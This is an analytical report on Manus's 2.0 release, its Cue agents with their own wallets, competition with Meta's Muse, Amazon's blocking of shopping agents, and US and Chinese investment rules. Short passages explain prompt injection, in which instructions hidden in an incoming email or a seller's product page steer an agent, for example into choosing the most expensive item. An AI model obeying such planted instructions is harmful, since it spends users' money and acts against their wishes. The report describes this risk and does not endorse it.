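Manus launched version 2.0 on 28 September, four weeks after regaining its independence. The new harness, Cascade, starts each project with few tools and adds specialised ones only when needed. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, took 28.2% less time to finish tasks and cost 32% less to run.

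These figures come from "one tested configuration". Manus did not say which model or tasks it used or how many times it ran the test, so another customer's savings could be much larger or smaller. Cost fell by more than token use, so the cost per token fell by about 11%. Better caching, cheaper models or shorter use of the virtual machines could each explain that. The price of a credit has halved since 2025, and a 32% saving alone would not make up for that.

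Cascade seems to go against Ji's 2025 warning that adding tools in the middle of a task spoils the cache. The two are compatible if the harness adds new instructions at the end of the context and leaves the beginning unchanged. Manus has not explained how the harness works, but it may well work this way, because since January 2026 it has supported Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can read when it needs them.

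With version 2.0, Manus also promotes the Cloud Computer, a virtual machine that is always on. It can host a multiplayer game or run a shop's weekly report while the customer's laptop is closed. When Manus introduced it in April, the company explained that all tasks on the same Cloud Computer share one hard drive, so a sales report can use data that the agent saved months earlier. The blog post *Manus is renting cloud computers to its own AI agent* lists the original prices as $10, $30 and $50 a month, for machines with 1, 4 and 8 gigabytes of memory.

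The third big change is that Manus can now start a task in response to an event in a connected service, such as a new e-mail, a Slack message or a change in an advertisement's performance. It could already run tasks at set times. The new feature helps businesses respond quickly to complaints, but it also means that a stranger can start a task by sending an e-mail. If the e-mail contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no AI developer has fully solved it.

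Customers can also finish the work themselves in the desktop app, renamed Manus Studio. Its video editor keeps each clip, caption and piece of music separate, so a user can change a song without generating the whole video again. A Manus employee tried it on 125 holiday clips, almost two hours of footage. The agent first produced a video of 12 minutes and 48 seconds, longer than planned, then cut repetitive parts to reach 10 minutes and 50 seconds. This example is the company's own advertising, but it shows the kind of job Manus wants customers to bring.

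Manus has two newer offers, one for more technical customers and one for businesses. Manus Flex, launched on 29 September, lets users connect their own account with a model supplier. They pay the supplier directly for the model and use Manus credits only for the other services, which shifts Manus's largest variable cost to the customer. The Team Plan costs the same as an individual plan, $20 a month per paid seat for 4,000 credits, and lets colleagues pool their credits.

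### Cue, and an agent with its own wallet

In Cue, each agent has its own e-mail address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can send messages, pay for things within a budget, and take calls and leave its user a summary. Several agents can join a group chat and divide up a job. In Manus's example, one researches venues for a launch in New York, another makes a shortlist and a third drafts the presentation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* that Cue is free during early access but requires an invitation code.

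Xiao Hong explained the idea in a post the day after the launch. According to DoNews, he wrote that something with its own phone number, e-mail, means of payment and computer, plus enough intelligence, could perhaps already count as a "person". A more practical reason to give an agent its own accounts is that it can then lose only what is in them, as long as the user has not connected anything else. An agent that works from its user's inbox and bank card can do as much damage as the user could.

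Suppose a user gives an agent $150 to buy headphones. The agent finds a pair for $129, but $12 for delivery and 8.5% sales tax bring the total to about $152, so it keeps looking. A $119 pair comes to about $141. The agent pays from its wallet, gets the receipt at its own address and can answer if the courier calls.

The budget limits how much the agent can spend but doesn't prevent bad purchases. The agent could order the wrong model, miss a no-returns policy or trust a fake shop. If the shop's website crashes just after payment, the agent may conclude that the order failed and place it again. Here the remaining $9 would prevent a second order, but a $50 pair costs about $66 with delivery and tax, so the agent could buy two within its budget. A dishonest seller could also hide instructions in a product page telling the agent to choose the most expensive version.

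Manus did not say in its launch announcement who holds the money in the wallet or who pays for a mistake. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to form a binding contract if its actions are legally attributable to the person it acts for. So a user who set the budget and asked for headphones would probably be bound by the sale, though the shop would still have to deliver what it advertised.

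If the agent chose badly, the user's best claim would be against Manus, and its success would depend on Manus's terms and local consumer law. Card fraud protection probably would not cover the purchase, because the user had allowed the agent to pay. It is harder to say who should bear the loss if someone used hidden instructions to trick the agent. The user never wanted the purchase, but the shop may have had no part in the trick and no way to know about it.

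### What outside tests found

Manus's best-known test results are self-reported. In March 2025, it said it had scored 86.5% on the easiest questions in the GAIA benchmark, 70.1% on the middle level and 57.7% on the hardest. OpenAI had reported 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6% for Deep Research. GAIA questions have short answers that a program can check, so the scores are weak evidence of whether Manus can produce a good report or a working website.

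Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review tried Manus on three assignments that same month: listing journalists who cover Chinese technology, searching for New York apartments, and finding candidates for an award for young innovators. The agent did reasonably well on the first two after some feedback. It had more trouble with the third, partly because paywalls and tests designed to keep out bots blocked some of the pages it needed.

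The most demanding independent test is the Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. They gave each agent the freelancers' briefs and files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

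Manus ranked first of six systems, successfully completing 6 of 240 freelance projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 5 (2.1%), so Manus's lead could easily have been luck and is weak evidence that it was better than its rivals. The low success rates are good evidence that agents could rarely complete a whole freelance job in late 2025.

These tests are out of date, because the large AI companies have replaced all the models that competed in October 2025 and Manus has replaced its harness. Manus 2.0 should do considerably better than 2.5%, because it can use much stronger models, but so should its competitors. The Cascade figures do not help to compare Manus with its competitors, because they measure cost and speed against Manus's own older system.

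### Meta's Muse

On 8 September, a week after Manus announced its independence, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send e-mails, book travel and shop. Two weeks later, Muse was the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Revell (2026), *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*.

Muse's growth continued into October. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Americans had downloaded the app 10.2 million times within 40 days, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower. Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million that quickly. Sensor Tower also estimated that 30% of US users were still using Muse a week after installing it. If that rate held for everyone who downloaded the app, about 3 million people stayed past the first week.

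Meta bought some of this attention. Sensor Tower estimated that 23% of Meta's advertising spending went to Muse in September and 39% in early October. Meta can also promote the app to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Manus had access to that kind of distribution for a few months, until its separation from Meta.

Muse competes more directly with Cue than with Manus's main product. People who want an agent to book a flight will compare Muse with Cue, and Muse is already on millions of phones. A marketing team that needs a video or a website has less reason to choose Muse. Manus is looking for other ways to reach consumers, and on 13 October it announced a partnership with the phone maker OPPO to bring agents to smartphones.

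### The model companies and free agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents that run on their own models. Xiao points out that Codex and Claude Cowork, the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not exist in their present form when his team created Manus. But that head start matters much less now. A company that makes its own model pays only what the model costs to run, while Manus also pays its supplier's profit. The model company can also train the model to work well with its own harness.

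Manus's selling point is that it can use models from different companies. It advertises that it picks the best one for each part of a task, so one model might write the code for a video and another generate the pictures. This is an advantage as long as different companies lead in different kinds of work. It would matter less if one company's model became the best at nearly everything, or if suppliers stopped selling to Manus.

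More companies are entering the market for personal agents. 华尔街见闻's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue* describes the market as fiercely competitive. A week earlier, the same site reported that Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's AI company, was popular and that OpenAI planned to enter the market.

OpenClaw, at the other end of the market, is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server. They choose a model and pay its supplier directly. Nous Research, an American company known for its openly available Hermes models, offers a similar free program called Hermes Agent. These programs suit people who are happy to set up a server and look after its security, which Manus does for a fee.

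Manus's products have become more like OpenClaw over the past year. In March 2026 it released a desktop app that let its agent use files and programs on the customer's computer. *Meta's Manus drops desktop AI* (Poddar, 2026) describes the app as a step into competition with OpenClaw. The Cloud Computer gives customers an always-on machine like the ones OpenClaw users set up themselves, and Flex lets them bring their own model. A customer who uses both is paying Manus mainly for its harness and for convenience.

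### Amazon's block on Muse

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch, that Amazon had shut the agent out of its store. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had refused. When Muse tried to shop there, it now got a pop-up window saying it had no authorisation.

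Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent. Meta had said that its model cannot access users' passwords. Both could be true. Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud, so Amazon's customers would be giving Meta their passwords, but Meta keeps them in separate storage that the model cannot read.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Much of that comes from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results. They have less reason to pay if an agent reads the results and ignores the ads.

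The policy doesn't apply only to Meta. Amazon had already blocked Google's shopping agent, Project Mariner, and agents from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, according to EMARKETER. It added more blocks against OpenAI in November 2025. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers prepare for AI agents, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon "doesn’t want to just be the back end of the internet". Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has also added code that tells bots not to buy things for users.

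Courts have given agents only limited protection. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of parts of the site that need a login. A judge ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August.

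The appeals court's reasoning depended on where the software ran. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the federal law against hacking. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies not to connect their own systems directly to the websites their agents visit.

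Muse and Manus's ordinary agent both make that kind of connection, because they browse from virtual machines in the cloud, so the ruling may not protect either of them. Manus can instead work through a browser on the customer's own computer, much as Comet does. Even then, the court left open whether Amazon could sue over a breach of its terms or on other grounds. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon returned to court in September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted.

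A court victory would not force Amazon to make its store easy for agents to use, either. Amazon could still look for signs of automated browsing and block the agents it detects. It is unclear whether Amazon blocks Manus or Cue, but the shopping example above works only in shops that accept agents. Cue's separate identities could help in shops that only want agents to identify themselves, but could also make the agents easier to recognise and refuse.

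Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that by late November the two companies were negotiating an end to the block. The main issues were how Muse would handle search results and advertising, which suggests that Amazon's concerns were at least partly commercial. An agreement would probably need both chief executives' approval and could set a pattern for other retailers, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse shopping bot could get Amazon access back* (2026). Manus would have less bargaining power in such talks because it has far fewer users to offer Amazon than Meta does and rents much of its computing power from Amazon.

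## Which rules and suppliers constrain Manus under its new owners?

American funds may still be able to invest in Manus, but a rule the US Treasury proposed in October 2026 would probably stop them. Anthropic, one of Manus's model suppliers, refuses to serve companies controlled from China. Manus may be such a company, but its shareholdings are not public. Beijing would be more likely to approve a Hong Kong listing if Manus moved its parent company to China, but the move would make it harder for Manus to raise American money and keep using Anthropic's models.

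### What the American investment rules cover

The US Treasury Department's outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They apply to Americans who invest in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. The rules ban some investments and require investors to report others within 30 days of completing them.

A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters there or does business mainly from there. It also counts if Chinese people and companies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board. Chinese citizens are included wherever they live, unless they are also citizens or permanent residents of the United States. The founders' shares therefore still count after their move to Singapore if they remain Chinese citizens. All the shareholders named since the buyback are Chinese, so Manus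 very probably meets the ownership threshold.

The rules cover a Chinese AI company only if it develops certain kinds of AI system, including systems for military use, mass surveillance, cybersecurity or controlling robots, and any system trained with more than 10^23 calculations. Software that runs on a model also counts as an AI system, but under a note to the rules, a company "develops" such software only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model. The rules therefore don't cover a company that builds a harness around someone else's unmodified model.

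The rules exempt an American buyer that acquires every Chinese-held interest in a company, provided the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. This exemption helps explain why Meta said, when it bought Manus, that no Chinese ownership would continue and that Manus would end its operations in China.

### The inquiry into Benchmark

Semafor reported on 9 May 2025 that the Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved it because Manus's parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and because Manus used other companies' models instead of developing its own.

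The Cayman registration was a weak defence because the rules also apply to a foreign parent with a stake in a Chinese company doing covered work, if that company accounts for more than half of the parent's revenue, profit or spending. Most of Manus's engineers worked in China in the spring of 2025, so much of its spending was probably there.

The argument about models was much better, but Ji had written in March that the product ran partly on fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The rules exempt fine-tuning a model for a company's own internal use, but Manus was selling a product. It is debatable whether fine-tuning is a "substantive modification".

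If it is, the amount of computing power matters. A common estimate for training a language model is six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of training text. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, on up to 18 trillion tokens. That gives about 7.6 × 10^23 calculations for the 7-billion-parameter version, well above the reporting threshold, and about 7.8 × 10^24 for the 72-billion-parameter version, below the 10^25 at which the rules ban an investment. If Manus had modified one of these models, and Alibaba's original training counts, Benchmark would have had to report the investment but could have made it.

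Benchmark may still have had time to report it when Semafor published its story. If the round closed after 9 April, the 30 days had not run out.

Manus's move to Singapore could have complicated the politics of the case, but the legality of Benchmark's investment depended on Manus's status when Benchmark bought its shares. Manus announced the move in June, after Benchmark had invested and the Treasury's review had become public. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* nonetheless suggests that the Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved.

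The Treasury has not announced a result. Benchmark could have faced a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction for a violation, and selling its shares to Meta would not have removed that liability.

### Could an American fund invest now?

Under the current rules, an American fund would face much the same question as Benchmark did, which is whether Manus substantively modifies the models it uses. If it does, the fund would probably have to report the investment; otherwise it could invest freely. Benchmark would have had to answer that question again to join the buyback, because the rules make no exception for follow-on investments.

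Morgan Lewis argues that the Chinese order weakened many relocated companies' defence that they had left China. Beijing has shown that it can still undo the sale of such companies. This matters most for companies with mixed ownership. Manus probably counts as Chinese under the American rules anyway because of its shareholders.

The Treasury proposed much stricter rules on 22 October 2026, two weeks after Manus announced its funding round. It did so under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which Congress passed in December 2025. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system". The proposal would also remove the tests of purpose and computing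 power.

According to Rhodium Group, the new definition includes agent software. The proposal would also count a company as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management, or if its main business activities are in China, wherever its official headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks this is likely meant to prevent "a Manus 2.0 situation", another dispute like the one over Benchmark.

| | Rules in force | October 2026 proposal |
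|---|---|---|
| Is Manus Chinese? | Very probably, because of its shareholders | Very probably, and it would be harder to argue otherwise |
| Is its agent covered? | Only if Manus substantively modifies a model that meets the tests | Yes, on Rhodium Group's reading |
| Can an American fund join a private round? | Probably, though it may have to report the investment | Probably not |
| Can Americans buy shares on a stock exchange? | Yes | Yes, in general |

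It is less certain whether the final rule will keep the note about software built on other companies' models. If it does, Manus would still have an argument. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The law firm Wiley writes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* that the new rules would not be retroactive. An American fund could therefore try to invest in the next few months, but it might then be barred from ever putting more money into the company. Beijing's reported limits on American capital would be another obstacle.

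The fund would also have to make the legal judgement largely on its own. The COINS Act allows the Treasury to give investors confidential feedback on a planned deal, according to O'Melveny, but Morgan Lewis found in May that this service did not exist yet.

American pension funds and endowments could hold a small indirect interest in Manus through Chinese venture funds without breaking any rule, even if they could not buy the shares themselves. The current rules can apply when an American puts money into a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese AI and the fund later does so. They exempt stakes of up to $2 million, larger stakes if the fund promises not to use the investor's money for covered deals, and money committed before the rules took effect in January 2025.

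### American lists of Chinese companies

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military, called the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Tencent called the listing a mistake. IDG Capital, which co-led Manus's October round, was on the list for most of 2024 until the Pentagon removed it that December. Boyu, HSG and ZhenFund do not seem to have been on it. The Pentagon revises the list every year.

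The list's main direct effect is to keep companies out of Pentagon contracts. It does not stop Americans from investing in a listed company or trading with it. Under the Treasury's proposal, a deal that investors would otherwise only have to report would be illegal if the target or one of its affiliates is listed.

The list probably matters less to Manus than it first appears, because Tencent holds a minority stake, which does not usually make two companies affiliates. If the final rule bans investment in agent software altogether, the list makes no difference. It could matter if the ban does not cover Manus's agent and Tencent has more control over Manus than the reports suggest.

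### Which models Manus can buy

Manus has not published a list of the models it uses now. The press still named Anthropic as a supplier in April 2026, when Meta owned the company. Manus probably still uses Claude, but no one has publicly confirmed this.

Anthropic already barred customers in China under its terms, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled from China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in China or in another country Anthropic does not serve.

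Ownership restrictions were not a problem for Manus while it belonged to Meta. The buyback made them relevant again, and whether they apply may depend on how much the founders and employees own. Anthropic's 50% test counts stakes held by companies, whereas the Treasury's also counts those held by individual Chinese citizens.

Suppose the founders and employees held 60% of Manus after the buyback and Chinese investors held 40%. If Manus then sold 12.5% of the company to Chinese investors in the October round, the founders and employees would have 52.5% and the investors 47.5%, just below Anthropic's limit. If the founders and employees had started with 50%, the investors would now have about 56%, which is over the limit.

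The founders and employees needed about 57% in August to keep the investors below half. At the buyback price, that stake was worth $1.14 billion. They could have afforded it if they had owned about that much before Meta's purchase and reinvested all their proceeds, but nobody has published their earlier stake or how much they reinvested.

Even if Chinese owners hold less than half of Manus, Anthropic's ban could still apply, because it covers any form of Chinese control. Anthropic may also have examined Manus's ownership and decided to keep it as a customer. Neither company has commented. Buying Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service would probably not get Manus around the ban, since Bedrock customers also have to accept Anthropic's terms.

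OpenAI and Google don't offer their models in mainland China either, but their restrictions have focused on where a customer is rather than who owns it, which makes them easier for a company in Singapore to satisfy. However, either supplier could adopt a rule like Anthropic's, and Manus would have little influence over that decision.

Manus Flex may partly get around the problem. If an American business connects its own Anthropic account, Anthropic is selling to that business and not to Manus. Manus has not given this as a reason for launching Flex, and the savings on model costs would be enough to explain the launch.

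Losing Claude would hurt Manus but not shut it down, because the harness works with other models. Manus could rely more on Qwen and other open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It will need models like these for its planned Chinese products. But the best argument for allowing American investment under the current rules is that Manus does not develop AI, and that becomes harder to argue the more Manus modifies open models.

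### A Chinese parent and a Hong Kong listing

In May, the founders discussed a joint venture incorporated in China. The idea was still under consideration in June, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Such a company has both Chinese and foreign shareholders and is subject to Chinese company law. July accounts of the buyback plan did not mention the joint venture, but AsiaOne mentioned it again in October. AsiaOne also cited a Reuters source who said that no process for a Hong Kong listing would start before 2027. Manus has not publicly committed to the joint venture or the listing.

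The choice of parent company would affect how Manus can list. In a red-chip structure, an offshore company, often registered in the Cayman Islands, owns a Chinese business and lists its shares in Hong Kong. In an H-share listing, the listed company is incorporated in mainland China. Foreign investors have traditionally preferred red chips.

China's securities regulator now prefers H-shares. The law firm Withers reports in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) that the regulator cleared only one red-chip listing in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. In March, the regulator confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle their offshore structures before listing. It still approves some red-chip listings, and *Chinese self-driving firm Momenta eyes US$750m in Hong Kong IPO* (Qi, 2026)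 describes Momenta's as the second approved that year.

Manus has a better case than most companies for keeping its offshore structure. Withers expects the regulator to be more open to companies with genuine foreign operations, and Manus has its headquarters in Singapore and its customers outside China. But Withers warns that recently built structures attract more scrutiny, and Manus reorganised only in 2025.

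After the April order, Manus would be taking a large risk if it listed without asking the Chinese regulator for clearance, even though it might not formally need it. Under China's 2023 listing rules, an offshore company generally needs clearance only if its Chinese subsidiaries account for more than half of its revenue, profit or assets, and its operations or most of its senior managers are also Chinese. Manus sells through a Singapore company, so it might fall below the financial threshold, but the rules require the regulator to judge by substance rather than form.

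An H-share listing would please the regulator but would require a major reorganisation, in which Manus put a Chinese company at the top of the group and its investors exchanged their shares for shares in that company. Its engineers could stay in Singapore, but the group would count as Chinese under the Treasury's rules regardless of who owned it, and Anthropic's ban would be much harder to avoid. If a foreign company later tried to buy Manus, the deal would clearly fall under China's investment review.

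If Manus listed in Hong Kong, American funds that cannot join its next private round could still buy its stock. According to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, the Treasury's current rules exempt publicly traded securities, and its proposed rule keeps an exclusion for stock purchases. O'Melveny adds that the COINS Act exempts underwriting services for a listing, so American banks could help sell the shares.

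A Hong Kong listing may take longer than reported. The exchange's ordinary rules require a company to have had the same ownership and control throughout its most recent audited financial year. Meta owned Manus until August 2026, so 2027 will be the first full calendar year under the present owners. Manus might have to wait until early 2028, unless the exchange makes an exception or Manus qualifies under the separate rules for specialist technology companies.

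### What Chinese ownership means for customers' data

Manus told users in August that it stores their data in the United States and Singapore. Engineers in Beijing, where Manus has been hiring, can still read that data if the company gives them access. Chinese law also requires companies and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. There is no public evidence that officials have asked Manus for customer data or that Manus has handed any over.

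European regulators treat remote access from China as a transfer of data to China. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, largely because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. Manus would face the same problem if its Beijing staff worked with European customers' files. A European business that uploads personal data to Manus has its own duties, so it should ask where both the servers and the people with access are located.

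Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted giving large amounts of sensitive personal data, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, to companies that are at least half owned by Chinese businesses. A business can share such data with a supplier covered by the rule only under strict security requirements. Founders who live in Singapore do not automatically count towards that half, so whether the rule covers Manus again depends on its unpublished shareholdings. A marketing team that uses Manus to edit a video is unlikely to be affected, but a hospital or bank would need to know who owns Manus before uploading its records.

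## What did the case change for other AI startups founded in China?

The order made it much riskier to build an AI company in China, move it to Singapore and sell it to an American buyer. Chinese officials have also reportedly told leading AI firms to get approval before accepting American investment, and told some of their top staff to ask permission before travelling abroad. Neither requirement seems to appear in a published rule. A few startups have since pulled back from offshore structures or American business, though not always because of Manus. Startups able to rely on Chinese investors can still raise very large sums.

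### The route through Singapore

Critics call the strategy "Singapore washing". Founders build a product with engineers in China, move the headquarters and key staff to Singapore, raise money from American funds and eventually sell to an American company. Manus did all of this within ten months of its launch, although it took Benchmark's money shortly before the move. Hundreds of Chinese companies had gone to Singapore before it, according to the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*

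The strategy of moving to Singapore is older than the American limits on AI investment, which Asia Times gives as its cause. The clothing retailer Shein moved its headquarters there in 2021, and many Chinese cryptocurrency founders went there to escape crackdowns at home, as Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) points out.

AI founders had other reasons to leave China. Competition there was intense and demand was weak. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI startups look overseas to cash in on more mature markets* (2025) described Manus as one of a growing number of startups that put foreign customers first. A company in Singapore could also use American models that were unavailable in China. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* adds easier access to chips and escape from the label "Chinese AI company", which can put off partners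 in America and Europe. Access to chips matters little to Manus because it rents its models.

The American investment rules pushed founders the same way. In January 2026 the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, listed what a startup would need to qualify for American money: a headquarters abroad, most of its revenue and spending outside China, no state investors, data stored outside China, and marketing that played down its origins. If the rules became stricter, it might also have to limit the number of Chinese passport holders in senior jobs.

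Manus had done nearly all of this but kept its Chinese founders. But the more thoroughly a startup cut its ties with China to satisfy the US Treasury, the more it seemed to officials in Beijing to be taking technology and engineers away from China.

Semafor writes, without naming a source, that Manus had reportedly gotten Beijing's approval for its move to Singapore. If so, officials tolerated the relocation and objected only when Manus sold itself to Meta less than six months later.

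### What Beijing requires of other companies

The evidence for the new restrictions varies a great deal.

| Restriction | Who it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before accepting American capital | Moonshot and StepFun, with similar limits planned for ByteDance | Anonymous sources, April 2026 |
| Permission before travelling abroad | Some top AI staff and founders, and some of their relatives | Anonymous sources, May and September 2026 |
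| Security review of investments abroad | Companies and individual residents in China | State Council Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026 |
| Exit bans for breaking rules such as those on technology exports | Chinese citizens | State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026 |

The limit on American capital is the change most closely linked to Manus. On 24 April, three days before the order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms, including the model developers Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Reuters first wrote that regulators had told ByteDance this, then corrected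 its story to say that they had only decided it.

Bloomberg's sources said the restriction stemmed from the Manus sale, and their account is the best evidence that the case changed policy towards other companies. But the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry did not respond to requests for comment. While the guidance stays private, a startup that has not received it cannot tell whether it would also need approval.

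Travel limits began before the Manus sale. Beijing reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

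Bloomberg's sources added in September that the travel limits covered well-known startup founders. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which relays the report, notes that the limits are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the families of all restricted specialists need permission.

The published regulation on travel is narrower. Article 4 of Order 841, in Xinhua's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows government departments to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules such as those on technology exports and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for the ban. Officials must normally explain their decision in writing, but not if doing so could affect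 national security.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials cannot stop people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. Order 841 therefore does not seem to authorise the reported system, in which specialists need permission to leave even if they have broken no rule. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, argues in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong. But the article would have applied to him only if officials had found that he broke a relevant rule, and they have announced no such finding.

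Order 837 matters more to a startup thinking of relocating. It provides for national security reviews of investments abroad and of later transfers of the assets, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Sending engineers to work abroad can also count as exporting technology, though this matters only if China already bans or restricts the export of that technology.

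Lawyers could justify the Manus order only by reading the rules on foreign investment *in* China very broadly. Under Order 837, officials could review the move to Singapore as a Chinese investment abroad, before any foreign buyer appeared. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) warns that even a deal made entirely outside China may need a Chinese review, wherever the companies are registered. Han Kun's *当对外投资监管延伸至个人* (2026) adds that the rules may reach Singapore companies owned by people who have lived there for years but still hold Chinese passports.

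The Manus case probably did not cause this regulation. The government put it on its legislative agenda in 2025 and spent more than a year drafting it. The State Council approved it ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The sale may have sped up the work or influenced the wording, but the official explanation does not mention the sale.

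### A chill, or a narrow prohibition?

The day after the order, Ren (2026) wrote in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened* that it was sending "shock waves through the venture capital world". Ren compared it with Beijing's halting of the $34 billion listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in 2020, which began a years-long crackdown on the industry. O’Melveny expected a "chilling effect" on international deals for AI companies with Chinese origins. DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* (2026) claims that founders are cancelling plans to move abroad, pursue acquisitions or raise Western money, but names none of them.

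Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account affiliated with CCTV, responded to such fears on 30 April with a commentary headlined, in Geopolitechs's translation, "Blocking the Manus acquisition is not about restricting AI companies from going global." It argued that Chinese AI companies may expand abroad, raise money and work with foreign partners, but that a foreign buyer may not take "actual control" of important technology developed in China without a review. Manus's mistake, according to the commentary, was to build its product with Chinese resources, repackage itself as Singaporean and then sell everything to Meta.

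This line is less clear than it sounds. The commentary also quotes Xu Shan, of a state research academy, who listed Manus's transfer of its headquarters and core development to Singapore among the deal's notable features. A startup could move both abroad without selling any shares to foreigners.

The assurance that companies can keep raising money is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report, six days earlier, that regulators were telling startups to turn down American investors. Yuyuan Tantian cannot bind the NDRC, so founders can use the commentary as a guide to official thinking but not as permission.

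Some analysts think Meta and Manus handled the sale badly. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Semafor that any normal person in the business would have known the risk of angering Beijing. Grace Shao, who analyses Chinese AI, said that relocation was never really meant to be a last-minute step. If they are right, a company that relocates early and waits longer before selling may still succeed.

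Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, similarly told the Financial Times that founders who want to avoid attention should leave the mainland before they become visible or successful. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), Bloomberg also saw the travel limits leading ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. China could then lose some companies before they had built anything there. However, leaving early would not be a complete escape if Order 837 applies to Chinese citizens living in Singapore.

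### What companies have done

StepFun is the best-documented example of a startup abandoning its offshore structure. Bloomberg reported in April that the company was unwinding its overseas entities and bringing its capital into China, which could take months and lead to a large tax bill. StepFun might have done this even if Meta had never bought Manus, because it had started before the Manus order and was considering a $500 million listing in Hong Kong while regulators were discouraging offshore parent companies.

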